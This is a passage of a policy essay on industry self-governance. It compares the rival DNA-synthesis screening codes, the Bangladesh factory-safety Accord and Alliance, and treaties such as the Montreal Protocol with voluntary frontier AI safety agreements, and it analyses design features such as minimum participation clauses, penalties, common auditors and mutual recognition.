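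GeneArt and Blue Heron told Lok that their screening already differed little from the code. They declined to sign because the IASB planned to leave important technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to the companies. By then the dispute was mainly about who would control the standard.

On 19 November GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and its own Harmonized Screening Protocol. *Issues in Science and Technology* put their combined share of the world market at more than 80%. IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* claimed that they had about 80% of production capacity.

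The American government published draft guidance eight days later, so suppliers had three texts to choose from:

| | IASB code | IGSC protocol | Draft US guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Any company that wanted to take part | Five large companies, in private | Federal agencies |
| What software looks for | Close matches in a public database of known genes | Matches in public databases and a database of regulated pathogens | Orders whose closest match is a regulated microbe or toxin |
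| What happens after a match | An expert assesses the risk, then the company checks the customer | An expert accepts the order, rejects it or asks for more checks on the customer | The company verifies the intended use |
| Checks on suppliers | Planned yearly certificates and fake orders | Applicants must show they can screen | None |

Issues in Science and Technology found only minor differences between the two industry codes. John Mulligan, Blue Heron's chief scientific officer, had told Lok that companies might not sign the same document but that "it's going to come to the same thing."

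Competition from the IASB probably raised the larger companies' standard. In the summer two of them had proposed doing without experts, but by November they had accepted expert review. The IASB was not the only reason, since scientists had criticised the automated list and Blue Heron had used human reviewers for years. But the larger companies would have found it hard to launch a weaker code than the one their smaller rivals had published two weeks earlier.

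The IGSC invited every supplier to follow its protocol, but only members could help revise it. Smaller companies worried that the consortium would ignore their interests. Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum are in a similar position, since they can use the Forum's published guidance without gaining any control over it.

### What customers and governments contributed

The drug company AstraZeneca required its DNA suppliers to screen orders. It also sent someone to the workshop that finished the IASB code, but did not back any particular level of screening. Its purchasing rule gave suppliers a financial reason to screen but left the industry to decide how thoroughly.

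A few large customers can impose a rule on suppliers even if other customers are indifferent. Suppose a supplier needs 30 a year in sales to pay for its laboratory and staff, and the customers who don't care about screening spend 20 a year between them. Even a supplier that won all of their business would still need customers who insist on screening, so it would have to screen to survive. Large Western drug companies were among the most valuable customers, which may explain why Generay Biotech in Shanghai adopted the IASB code soon after its release.

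Governments were less consistent. Federal advisers recommended in 2006 that the United States require screening, but officials chose voluntary guidance. They feared binding rules would slow research and put American suppliers at a disadvantage to foreign ones.

The government's draft asked companies to investigate an order only if its closest match was on a list of regulated microbes and toxins. The SARS virus was not on the list, because officials did not want to hinder research on it, so an order for its genes could have gone through without investigation. At a workshop in January 2010, one participant warned that companies wanting cheap screening would adopt the government's method and their competitors would follow.

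The final guidance of October 2010 dropped a minimum length for the orders companies should screen but kept the closest-match method. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* calls the government's recommendations weaker and narrower than the companies' own. Epstein and colleagues' comparison is more favourable to the government. They point out that the IGSC's first protocol also limited its closer checks to regulated agents, whereas the guidance allowed companies to look for other dangerous sequences.

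Standards do not seem to have fallen as the workshop participant feared. The IGSC kept expert review, and its 2017 protocol covered more microbes than the guidance did. But the guidance may have slowed further improvement. Companies that were already doing more than the government asked had less reason to negotiate a stricter code, and the IGSC took eight years to publish its first major revision.

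### The code that survived and the suppliers outside it

The IGSC grew from five members to 23 by 2022, while the IASB code seems to have fallen out of use. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the EBRC, an engineering biology research consortium, notes that IGSC applicants must pass a test of their ability to screen but never have to retake it.

The IASB had planned stronger enforcement. It wanted to certify suppliers every year, let them display a seal of approval, and send them fake orders for dangerous sequences to see whether they noticed. The larger companies' code prevailed even though the IASB had the better plan for catching a member that stopped screening, so market share seems to have mattered more than the quality of enforcement.

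Public bodies later reinforced the IGSC's position. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *key policies* reports that California's two public university systems keep a list of suppliers that meet the IGSC's criteria. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the International Organization for Standardization included screening in a standard for synthetic genes in 2024, so there is now also a text that neither industry group controls.

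President Biden's 2023 order on AI went further by requiring recipients of federal research money to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened. President Trump revoked that requirement in 2025, and in June 2026 Epstein and colleagues still considered the future of American screening policy uncertain.

In 2010 most of the leading Chinese suppliers had endorsed neither industry code. By 2024 IGSC members had a majority of the world market, but a criminal could still order from a company that did not screen, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*. An attacker turned away by one supplier can try another and needs only one to accept, so a code that covers 95% of sales would stop a smaller share of attacks.

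The incentive to stay outside may also have grown. In 2010 *Issues in Science and Technology* argued that no supplier could gain much by refusing to screen, because screening was cheap and illegal orders were too few to support a business. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* finds that companies that screen are now at a disadvantage, which worsens as the price of DNA falls and the cost of expert review makes up more of that price. Two nonprofit projects now offer free screening software, which could reduce that disadvantage.

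### The Accord and the Alliance in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed 1,129 garment workers, according to Reinecke and Donaghey. Western brands that bought from those factories had relied mainly on private audits, which seldom examined whether a building was sound.

Unions and labour groups had already drafted a binding safety agreement, but it would take effect only if four companies signed. By the end of 2012 only PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, and the German retailer Tchibo had signed. After the collapse, unions and campaigners pressed the brands to sign a revised version, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. H&M, one of the largest buyers of Bangladeshi clothes, agreed on 13 May, and Inditex, Primark and dozens of others joined within days.

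H&M's decision may have persuaded some of the other brands to sign, which would be a case of critical mass. Others might have signed anyway, because the same disaster and public campaign put pressure on all the brands at once.

Gap said it would sign if the unions changed the terms on legal liability, but the unions refused. Many American retailers feared that a binding agreement would expose them to expensive lawsuits at home. In July, Gap, Walmart, Target and other companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The split was mostly by continent, but PVH and Abercrombie & Fitch joined the Accord, as did the Canadian retailer Loblaw.

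| Subject | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 200 companies, mostly European | Just under 30 companies, mostly North American |
| Factories | About 1,600 | Roughly 700 |
| Unions | Signed the agreement and had as many votes as companies on its steering committee | Could advise, but were not parties |
| Disputes | Unions could take a company to binding arbitration | Members had obligations to one another that unions could not enforce |
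| Funding | Up to $500,000 a year from each company, plus a duty to make repairs affordable for factories | Up to $1 million a year from each company, plus loans that some members offered to factories |
| Inspection | Engineers working for the Accord, with public reports | Engineering firms that the Alliance approved, with public reports |
| Leaving | Companies committed themselves for five years | Companies made a five-year commitment but could leave early if they paid what they owed |

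In 2016 the unions used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands, claiming that the companies had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time or helped to pay for them. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair more than 150 factories. The American retailers were therefore right that signing could cost them money, although the sum was small for a global brand.

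Donaghey and Reinecke (2017), in *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, attribute the differences to who was in charge. They describe the Accord as a form of industrial democracy, in which workers' organisations share decisions with companies, and the Alliance as corporate social responsibility, in which companies lead and workers mostly receive the benefits.

The Loop's *What can we make of transnational industrial democracy*, by researchers who have followed the Accord since 2013, also emphasises that the Accord represents workers independently of business. But few Bangladeshi garment workers belonged to a union, and the Accord only slightly increased their say inside the factories. Workers had less power to refuse to enter a cracked building than union officials on the steering committee had to make a brand pay for a fire exit.

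### One inspection standard for two agreements

The two bodies agreed on technical matters much sooner than on legal ones. In November 2013, they and the Bangladeshi government adopted common minimum standards for inspecting buildings, wiring and fire safety, with help from the International Labour Organization. The standards drew on Bangladesh's building code.

A few hundred factories made clothes for members of both bodies, which gave everyone a reason to agree on a common standard. Otherwise, one engineer might have told a factory to install a door that another would have told it to replace. The two bodies also accepted each other's inspections in shared factories, and a joint panel considered whether to close the most dangerous buildings.

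By late 2018 the Accord reported that its factories had completed about 90% of the repairs identified in their first inspections. The Alliance reported 93% when it closed that December. The higher figure does not show that the Alliance did better, because each body calculated its own rate and the Accord covered more than twice as many factories.

A programme can also raise its repair rate by expelling factories. If ten factories have ten faults each, and eight fix everything while two fix nothing, the repair rate is 80%. Dropping those two raises the rate to 100%, even though they are as dangerous as before. The Alliance suspended more than 170 factories, and the Accord stopped its members from buying from more than 100. The threat of losing customers pushed many owners to make repairs, but some expelled factories could still sell to other buyers.

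Competition did not lower the inspection standard, but the Alliance gave American retailers a way to avoid arbitration and union control. Whether that made workers less safe depends on what the retailers would have done without the Alliance. If the Accord had been the only option, public pressure might eventually have forced Walmart and Gap to join. Or they might have continued with private inspections, in which case the Alliance improved conditions in several hundred factories. Gap had refused the Accord before the Alliance existed, which supports the second possibility, but only for one company.

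### The two bodies after 2018

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned. Many of its members then used a new organisation, Nirapon, to oversee safety in their factories. Nirapon moved its operations out of Bangladesh in 2020 after a legal challenge there.

The Accord also faced a legal challenge in Bangladesh, and in 2020 it handed its inspections to a new local body, the RMG Sustainability Council. Factory owners, brands and unions share control of the council. The change made the inspections' future in Bangladesh more secure, but it also gave owners a say in the body that inspects their factories.

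Brands and unions separately renewed the binding agreement as the International Accord in 2021 and extended it to Pakistan in 2023. The stricter agreement therefore outlasted the looser one, perhaps because the unions had a contract they could press companies to renew. But the Alliance's largest members, Walmart and Gap, still stayed out, so five years of shared inspections had not removed their objection to the Accord's legal terms.

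### Limits of the comparison with AI

In both industries, rival groups agreed on technical standards within months but kept arguing over control or liability. The accord's signatories and the Paris signatories could likewise agree on how to test a model while disagreeing about who should supervise the tests. But AI developers have different incentives, and outsiders can see less of what they do.

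Only a few companies develop frontier AI, whereas about 50 made gene-length DNA in 2010, and the Accord and Alliance dealt with more than 2,000 factories. A smaller group is easier to bring together, but an AI agreement might collapse if OpenAI or Google left, while a factory inspection programme can continue if one factory drops out. The DNA industry is the better comparison in this respect, since five companies made most of its sales.

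Outsiders can also detect breaches more easily in the older industries. An engineer can see a missing fire door, and an inspector can send a DNA supplier a fake order. An evaluator can test a public AI model in a similar way, but the test would not show whether the lab skipped a safety check during training or let an unreleased model reach the internet. Evaluators embedded in the lab might find out if it gives them enough access.

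Customers had unusual power in both cases. Stephen Maurer, a public policy scholar who helped write the IASB code, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* that self-governance works only where suppliers have large customers, high fixed costs and thin profit margins. Frontier labs have high fixed costs, but they sell to millions of users and businesses, few of which could hurt a lab much by leaving. A customer that needs the most capable model may have no good alternative.

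The signatories in Bangladesh were the factories' customers, so they could make factories carry out repairs by threatening to buy elsewhere. The closest equivalent in AI would be a group of banks, hospitals and government departments that agreed to buy only from labs with an independent audit. The White House accord and the Paris Call instead depend mainly on the labs to police themselves.

AI developers also have much more to gain by moving first. Orders for DNA from dangerous microbes made up about 1% of the gene synthesis market, and nearly all of them were legitimate, so a supplier that ignored the codes could not win much extra business. Suppose such a supplier would save 1 unit of money a year by not screening and would risk losing 30 units in sales to careful customers. An AI lab that skips a two-month test might gain 40 units by releasing its model before a rival does. A loss of 30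 units would deter the DNA supplier but not the lab.

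## Design features that hold an agreement together

A rule will not stop a lab from releasing its model early if the lab gains more from the release than it loses by breaking the rule. The drafters of an agreement can change these gains and losses through its rules on who may join, when it takes effect, what members receive and what they lose by breaking their word. Each rule addresses a different kind of failure, and some make another kind worse.

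### Open accession on published terms

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has open membership, which treaty lawyers call open accession. Under *Article 16* of the protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme, a state becomes a party on the ninetieth day after it deposits a document accepting the treaty, without a vote by the members. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, lets its members bargain with each applicant, and China's entry took fifteen years.

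In the exclusion example, seven of the nine firms form a bloc and keep out the other two. Open accession brings all nine together, but each founder's profit falls from about 137 to 119, so the founders have little reason to offer it. A fixed entry fee could change that. Each outsider earns about 45 and would earn 119 in the larger bloc. If both joined at once and paid 70 each, the founders could split the 140 and end up with about 139 each. The newcomers would each keep 49, so all nine firms would be better off. In practice, a small developer may not have the cash, and a payment between competitors could lead to an antitrust case.

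Opening the door does nothing about free-riding. The fourth firm in the free-riding example still does better outside, however welcome it is.

Open accession can also attract companies that want to sign without doing the required work, as the Seoul signatories with no safety framework show. An agreement can reduce this problem by requiring applicants to meet a condition that outsiders can check, such as publishing a framework, before they are admitted. If members judge the applications, a rejected company should be able to appeal to someone outside the industry. To protect sensitive information, a new member could follow the common rules from its first day but receive other members' incident reports only after passing an audit.

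### Minimum participation clauses

A minimum participation clause delays an agreement until enough parties have joined. Suppose the nine firms in the free-riding example set the threshold at six. If six join, each gets 6 × 0.4 − 1 = 1.4, while the three outsiders get 2.4 each. None of the six will drop out before the start, because the agreement would then not take effect and the firm's own payoff would fall to zero. Without the clause, the stable agreement had only three members, who got 0.2 each.

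The threshold must also apply after the agreement has started. If the other five would carry on regardless, a member could leave and raise its payoff from 1.4 to 2. The clause does not specify which six firms join. Each firm would rather be an outsider, so they may all wait for others to join.

A threshold of nine looks even better, since every firm would get 2.6, more than even the outsiders get when six join. But a single refusal would keep the agreement from taking effect. If each firm has a 10% chance of refusing for some unrelated reason, all nine are willing to join only 39% of the time, while at least six are willing 99% of the time.

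Companies that hope to free-ride may still accept a minimum participation clause. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, studied a model in which countries choose the minimum themselves. The countries still settle on a binding minimum, and some of them stay outside the treaty. In the nine-firm example, a firm that does not yet know whether it will be inside or outside has reason to accept a threshold of six, because it can expect a payoff of at least 1.4, which is more than any firm gets when only three join.

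The Montreal Protocol shows how much the form of an agreement's threshold for taking effect matters. It needed eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controlled. Eleven small countries could not have brought it into force by themselves, but the text did not name any country as essential. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date it allowed.

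The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has still not taken effect, because 44 specific states must all ratify it first. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the organisation that prepares for the treaty, shows that 35 have done so. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. In a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments urged the nine to ratify and regretted the lack of progress over many years.

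If an agreement requires certain members to join, each of them has a veto, and one member's absence can give another an excuse to stay out or leave. The US Senate refused to approve the test-ban treaty in 1999. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association. A clause that makes each AI developer's commitments depend on what its rivals do can lead developers to leave one after another in much the same way.

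The test-ban treaty has not taken effect, but most of its monitoring system is already working. The treaty has 187 signatories, and 293 of its 321 planned monitoring stations were certified and working at the end of 2025, including one in China that qualified that year. On-site inspections, however, cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. AI developers could similarly start common tests while they wait for more signatures, and leave the more burdensome duties until the agreement reaches its threshold.

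A threshold for AI could follow the Montreal model and require, for example, five developers that together account for two-thirds of spending on frontier training. The ozone negotiators used figures from a past year so that countries could not manipulate their shares. AI drafters could do the same, but the leading developers change so quickly that figures even two years old might leave out an important company.

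There is little evidence that minimum participation clauses increase participation. Almost all international environmental treaties have one, but *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reported that little was known about how well they promote cooperation. Even a low threshold cannot create interest where there is none. The first Bangladesh safety agreement needed only four companies, and just two had joined before the Rana Plaza collapse.

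A minimum participation clause can also end a frozen split, in which two agreements persist because no firm will switch alone. Suppose switching costs 0.8 in the network example, so no firm in the group of four will switch alone. If all four promise to switch once all four have signed, each gains 0.45 overall.

### Benefits for members and costs for outsiders

An agreement can also encourage firms to join by reserving benefits for members, penalizing outsiders, or both. In the free-riding example, a firm gives up 0.6 by testing, whatever the others do, so it will join if the benefit and penalty exceed 0.6 in total. A benefit of 0.4 for members and a penalty of 0.3 for outsiders add up to 0.7, so all nine firms would join even without a minimum participation clause.

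The Montreal Protocol used trade in this way. Its *Article 4*, published by UNEP, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export the chemicals to non-members. Members also had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. Later amendments extended the import ban to more groups of chemicals. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy and sell.

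A country outside the treaty could escape the restrictions if it supplied data showing that it was following the limits and the members agreed that it was. An AI agreement could make a similar exception for a developer that refuses to sign but passes the same audit as the signatories.

Countries had reasons to join the Montreal Protocol besides its trade restrictions on non-members. Chemical companies developed substitutes, and in 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch. China and India joined after that. The treaty's success therefore does not show that trade restrictions alone would have been enough.

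In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) modelled a climate treaty that relied only on penalties for non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions, each of which could join a single club. Members had to keep a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested all 44 combinations of four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10%.

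No region joined when the club charged outsiders no tariff. With a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation, and with a price of $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. In one example, where the other rich countries had already joined a club with a $25 price, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside the club, because it would avoid $15.6 billion in trade losses and gain $36.7 billion from charging the tariff to others.

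The club broke down when its target carbon price was too high. With a target of $100, even a 10% tariff could not bring in every region. At medium tariffs, the $100 target led to a lower global average carbon price than a $50 target did. Most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and with few members charging it, staying out became even cheaper. Participation also depended on how much each region would have to change. Across the combinations with a tariff, Canada joined 88% of the time and South Africa, whose economy relies heavily on carbon, 45%.

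Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate and cannot form a second club, so his model cannot show whether penalties would bring outsiders in or lead them to organise against the members. He proposed changing international trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. AI developers have no such protection from retaliation. If two groups each penalised the other's members, switching groups would become harder and the split would deepen.

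Nordhaus also found that narrow penalties, such as tariffs based on the carbon content of each import, did little to persuade countries to join. One reason is that many emissions come from producing things that countries rarely export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity. Similarly, a government that refused to buy one uncertified AI model would put little pressure on a company that earns most of its money from other products.

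Some possible counterparts for AI already exist:

| Benefit or cost | How it could attract members | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Members receive warnings that outsiders do not | Exists among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Simpler dealings with a regulator | Signatories can show compliance in an agreed way | Exists under the European code |
| Government purchasing | Departments buy only from members that pass audits | No large government appears to require membership of a frontier safety agreement |
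| Insurance | Insurers charge members less | A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links cover for AI agents to audits, but no large scheme appears to reward membership of a frontier safety agreement |

Access to members' incident reports attracts newcomers more strongly as membership grows, but if an outsider has an accident that a withheld report could have prevented, the public suffers along with the company. An agreement could instead reserve cheaper insurance and access to government contracts for members, and still send urgent warnings to everyone.

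Direct payments to reluctant companies can also lead to endless bargaining. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that divide a gain of 300 equally and make decisions by majority vote. Two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on. The entry fee in the exclusion example would carry the same risk if members could renegotiate it after each new arrival.

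### Penalties only for those who sign

Penalties for members that break an agreement can change how a whole population of developers behaves, according to *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022). This holds even though the penalties don't apply to companies that never sign, which may include the most reckless developers.

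The model is a race between two developers that lasts about 100 rounds and ends with a large prize. A safe developer pays 1 a round for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5 in the main simulations, but may lose everything in a disaster. Before the race, each can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that commits and then acts unsafely is slowed down as a penalty, but one that openly refused to commit can take risks without penalty.

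The researchers simulated 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategy earns most. They compared five strategies:

- Commit, and act safely if the other developer commits too.
- Do the same, and also punish a partner that breaks its word.
- Commit, then cheat.
- Refuse to commit, but act safely anyway.
- Refuse to commit, and act unsafely.

When the risk of disaster was low, most developers refused to commit and took risks, which gave them the highest total payoff. At intermediate risks, safety was better for both developers, but competition favoured taking risks. In the lower part of this range, developers that committed and punished cheats became dominant. At higher risks, most developers acted safely without any commitment.

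Penalising every unsafe developer, whether or not it had signed up, did worse than the voluntary scheme. When punishment was severe and placed little burden on the punisher, it discouraged risk-taking even where developers would have gained by it. When punishment was less efficient, more developers acted unsafely in the middle range than under the voluntary scheme. In the voluntary scheme, developers gained little by refusing to commit because committed developers stopped taking precautions when they faced a rival that had refused. Safety levels were similar in a version where committed developers stayed safe regardless.

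Cheating persisted when punishing it slowed the punisher too much. In one case, the penalty cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher was still faster. In another, the same penalty stopped the punisher completely, and some cheats survived. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation instead, which would hurt the punisher less. Having an outside institution impose the penalty worked about as well, though a penalty half as large had less effect in the middle range.

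These results depend on a model in which a disaster takes away the unsafe developer's earnings but does not harm the public. Counting that harm would leave fewer cases in which risk-taking was best for society. The model also assumes that developers can see when a partner breaks its word. Han and colleagues left commitments among more than two developers for later work, so we cannot tell from the model whether a penalty would keep nine firms in an agreement.

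In the free-riding example, a member that secretly skips its tests saves 0.6. A penalty just above 0.6 would stop it if the others were certain to notice, but the penalty would have to be above 3 if they noticed only one time in five. Neither penalty gives an outsider a reason to join.

Someone must also be willing to impose the penalty, as the unions in Bangladesh were. An AI agreement could require each member to leave a deposit with an independent body, which would keep the money after a proven breach. This would not need a new law, but the members would have to agree in advance on what counts as a breach, so deposits would work poorly for vague promises such as having "robust" controls.

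### Common auditors

Auditors make breaches easier to detect, so an agreement can rely on smaller penalties. Some checks don't require access to a company's secrets. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework or publicly named its auditor. Outsiders can also test a released model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's in 2025, though this reveals little about what happens inside the company.

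An evaluator inside the company can see more than one outside it. METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests that a developer can give an evaluator access to its internal systems and still protect its most sensitive secrets. Since most evaluators have less access than METR, an agreement would need to state the minimum access that every member must give.

A developer could also use a digital fingerprint to show that it released the same model the auditor tested. The auditor runs the model file through a standard calculation that produces a short code, then repeats the calculation on the file used to serve customers. Changing even one of the model's weights would almost certainly produce a different code, and nobody can work out the weights from the code. The auditor still has to make sure it has the right file.

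Random sampling lets auditors find problems without reading every record. Suppose a company's safety monitors raised 200 alerts in three months and its staff ignored 10 of them. An auditor who examined 30 alerts at random would have about an 81% chance of finding at least one that was ignored. The company could not know in advance which records to clean up, and it would not have to disclose the other 170. The method fails if the company can hide alerts before the auditor draws the sample.

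Who pays the auditor may matter as much as what the auditor can see. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this in a trial with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the trial, some plants were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a common fund, and other inspectors checked part of their work. They reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

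The White House accord follows the weaker model, because each signatory chooses its own auditor. Its members could instead pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign auditors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, though, because few organisations can examine a frontier model and several already work for the companies they would audit. An auditor shared by every lab could also miss the same danger at all of them.

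The hardest thing to verify is how a company or country uses undisclosed chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI hardware, describe chips with an additional processor that could prove how the chips had been used or block forbidden uses. The proposal would also require inspectors to track chips and watch factories. They suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices, which would give a 63% chance of finding a tampered device if a batch contained 1,000 tampered devices. Such a system would take time to build, so today's agreements have to rely mainly on documents, tests and people.

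### Mutual recognition between blocs

Mutual recognition offers much of the benefit of a merger without requiring anyone to switch. If the groups of five and four in the network example accept each other's audits, every firm has eight partners, and each partner is worth 0.25 to it.

| Group | Gain from partners before | Gain from partners after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
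| Four firms | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

The nine firms gain 10 in total and avoid the cost of switching. This assumes the whole benefit comes from audits. If half of it comes from confidential incident reports, which the groups still do not exchange, each firm in the larger group gains only 0.5 and each firm in the smaller one only 0.625.

Recognition can also weaken standards. Once all nine firms count as partners, a firm loses nothing by choosing the group with the cheaper audit. If the second group's audit costs 0.3 less because it omits an important test, all five members of the first group have a reason to switch. The groups therefore need a common minimum standard, like the one the Accord and the Alliance adopted in Bangladesh, before they recognise each other's results.

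Rival groups can take many years to trust each other's inspectors. The United States and the European Union agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but did not begin doing so until 2017. AI groups could start with a single test. Auditors from both groups could run it separately on the same model and compare the results before either group accepted the other's certificate.

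That approach would suit the White House accord and the Paris Call, which already share two members and have no conflicting duties. The Seoul and Chinese commitments would be harder to connect, because the Chinese companies publish much less about their tests and the two governments trust each other less. Recognition could still begin with public models, which auditors in both countries can test without entering a laboratory.

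Aarne and Petrie propose a more demanding solution for blocs that do not trust each other's equipment. Each bloc would make its own version of the processor that checks an AI chip, and the chip would work only if both versions gave the same answer. A hidden flaw in one version would be of little use unless the other had it too. Both sides would still need to trust the casing around the chip, perhaps by each building one layer of it. This design would cost more than a single processor and, like the rest of their proposal, is meant for the future.

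### The case for several agreements

So far, these features have served to bring companies under one agreement or to connect several. A single agreement may not be the best aim. Nobody yet knows which safety tests predict real accidents, so two groups that use different methods may learn more than one group that chooses a method too early. Competition between the two DNA codes also probably helped preserve expert review.

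A single agreement can allow experiments too, by letting members try different tests and publish the results in the same format. Groups with separate agreements have less reason to make their results comparable. If one group reports the share of dangerous requests its models refuse and the other reports how long experts took to break the safeguards, neither can tell whose method works better.

Smaller groups can also ask more of their members. Spycher and Winkler (2022) discuss this choice between a narrow but deep agreement and a broad but shallow one. In earlier research, asking less of each country could attract enough extra members to achieve more in total, though the total usually still fell well short of what would be best for the world.

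*Contrasting Future Paths for an Evolving Global Climate Regime* argues that a single treaty with targets for every country may cost less for what it achieves, but that several smaller agreements, each covering one part of the problem and enforced in its own way, would probably sustain more action. AI developers could likewise have separate agreements on protecting model weights, reporting incidents and testing for biological risks. A company could join all three, so this would not be a split between rival blocs. The argument offers little support for competing agreements on the same subject.

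Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006) defend separate groups more directly in *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*. In their model, two regional agreements can sustain wider participation than one global treaty. The countries interact repeatedly, and a threat to punish a country that breaks its agreement is believable only if the other countries would not prefer to cancel the punishment and resume cooperation immediately.

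The free-riding example shows how this can happen. Suppose that when a firm cheats, the other members stop testing for one round while the cheat makes amends by testing alone. In an agreement of three, each of the two punishers gets 0.4 during that round. They would get only 0.2 by forgiving the cheat, so they punish it. In an agreement of four, each punisher would still get 0.4 but would get 0.6 by forgiving, so they would forgive. A firm that expected forgiveness would have no reason to keep testing, so a single agreement cannot hold more than three firms. Two agreements can have three members each if members punish only the cheats in their own agreement, so six firms test instead of three.

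A different rule for punishment can remove this advantage. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009) finds that one agreement can include every country and still achieve an efficient result, if the countries care enough about the future. In the nine-firm example, only two firms would carry out each punishment. Each firm normally gets 2.6. When one has cheated, two others stop testing for a round and get 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 each, so they have no reason to forgive early. The cheat gets 1.8 in that round. It loses 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 it gained by cheating, so a patient firm keeps its promise.

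In these models, the number of agreements therefore matters less than who punishes a breach. The punishments would also be a bad idea in practice, because two labs would have to stop testing their AI systems to discipline a third. A fine or the loss of a deposit would work better in an AI agreement, because it would penalize the lab that broke the agreement without making anyone else's systems less safe.

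Having several agreements can also be a sign that cooperation has failed. Nordhaus found that ten identical countries with no penalties for outsiders would form five agreements of two countries each. Every country would belong to an agreement, but the average carbon price would be only a fifth of the efficient level, because each pair would consider only the damage to its own two members. Similarly, every leading AI developer could belong to at least one of many safety groups and still be required to do little.

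Separate agreements are therefore easiest to justify while methods are uncertain or when the agreements cover different subjects. They are hardest to justify for incident reports, because a warning helps more when it reaches more companies. Companies that want stricter terms can form a smaller group within the larger agreement instead of starting a separate one.

### Which feature addresses which failure

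Drafters can use the table below to check which failures a combination of features leaves uncovered and where a remedy for one failure can make another worse.

| Feature | Free-riding | Exclusion | Frozen splits | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open accession | Little effect | Removes members' power to refuse a qualified rival | Lets companies move, but does not pay for the move | Can worsen it by admitting companies that only want the signature |
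| Minimum participation | Makes each needed member's choice decisive | Little effect | Lets companies promise to switch together | Discourages open departure if the threshold continues to apply, but not secret cheating |
| Benefits for members and costs for outsiders | Works if the difference exceeds the cost of joining | Can worsen it if members control admission | Can worsen them if each group penalises the other | Gives members something to lose through expulsion |
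| Penalties for signatories | Little direct effect, and may discourage joining | Little effect | Little effect | Works if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the gain from cheating |
| Common auditors | Help limit benefits to companies that do the work | Reduce members' power to judge their rivals | Make results comparable across groups | Raise the chance of detection |
| Mutual recognition | Little effect | Offers another route if the second group is open | Gives companies a larger group of partners without switching | Can worsen it if one group accepts weak audits |
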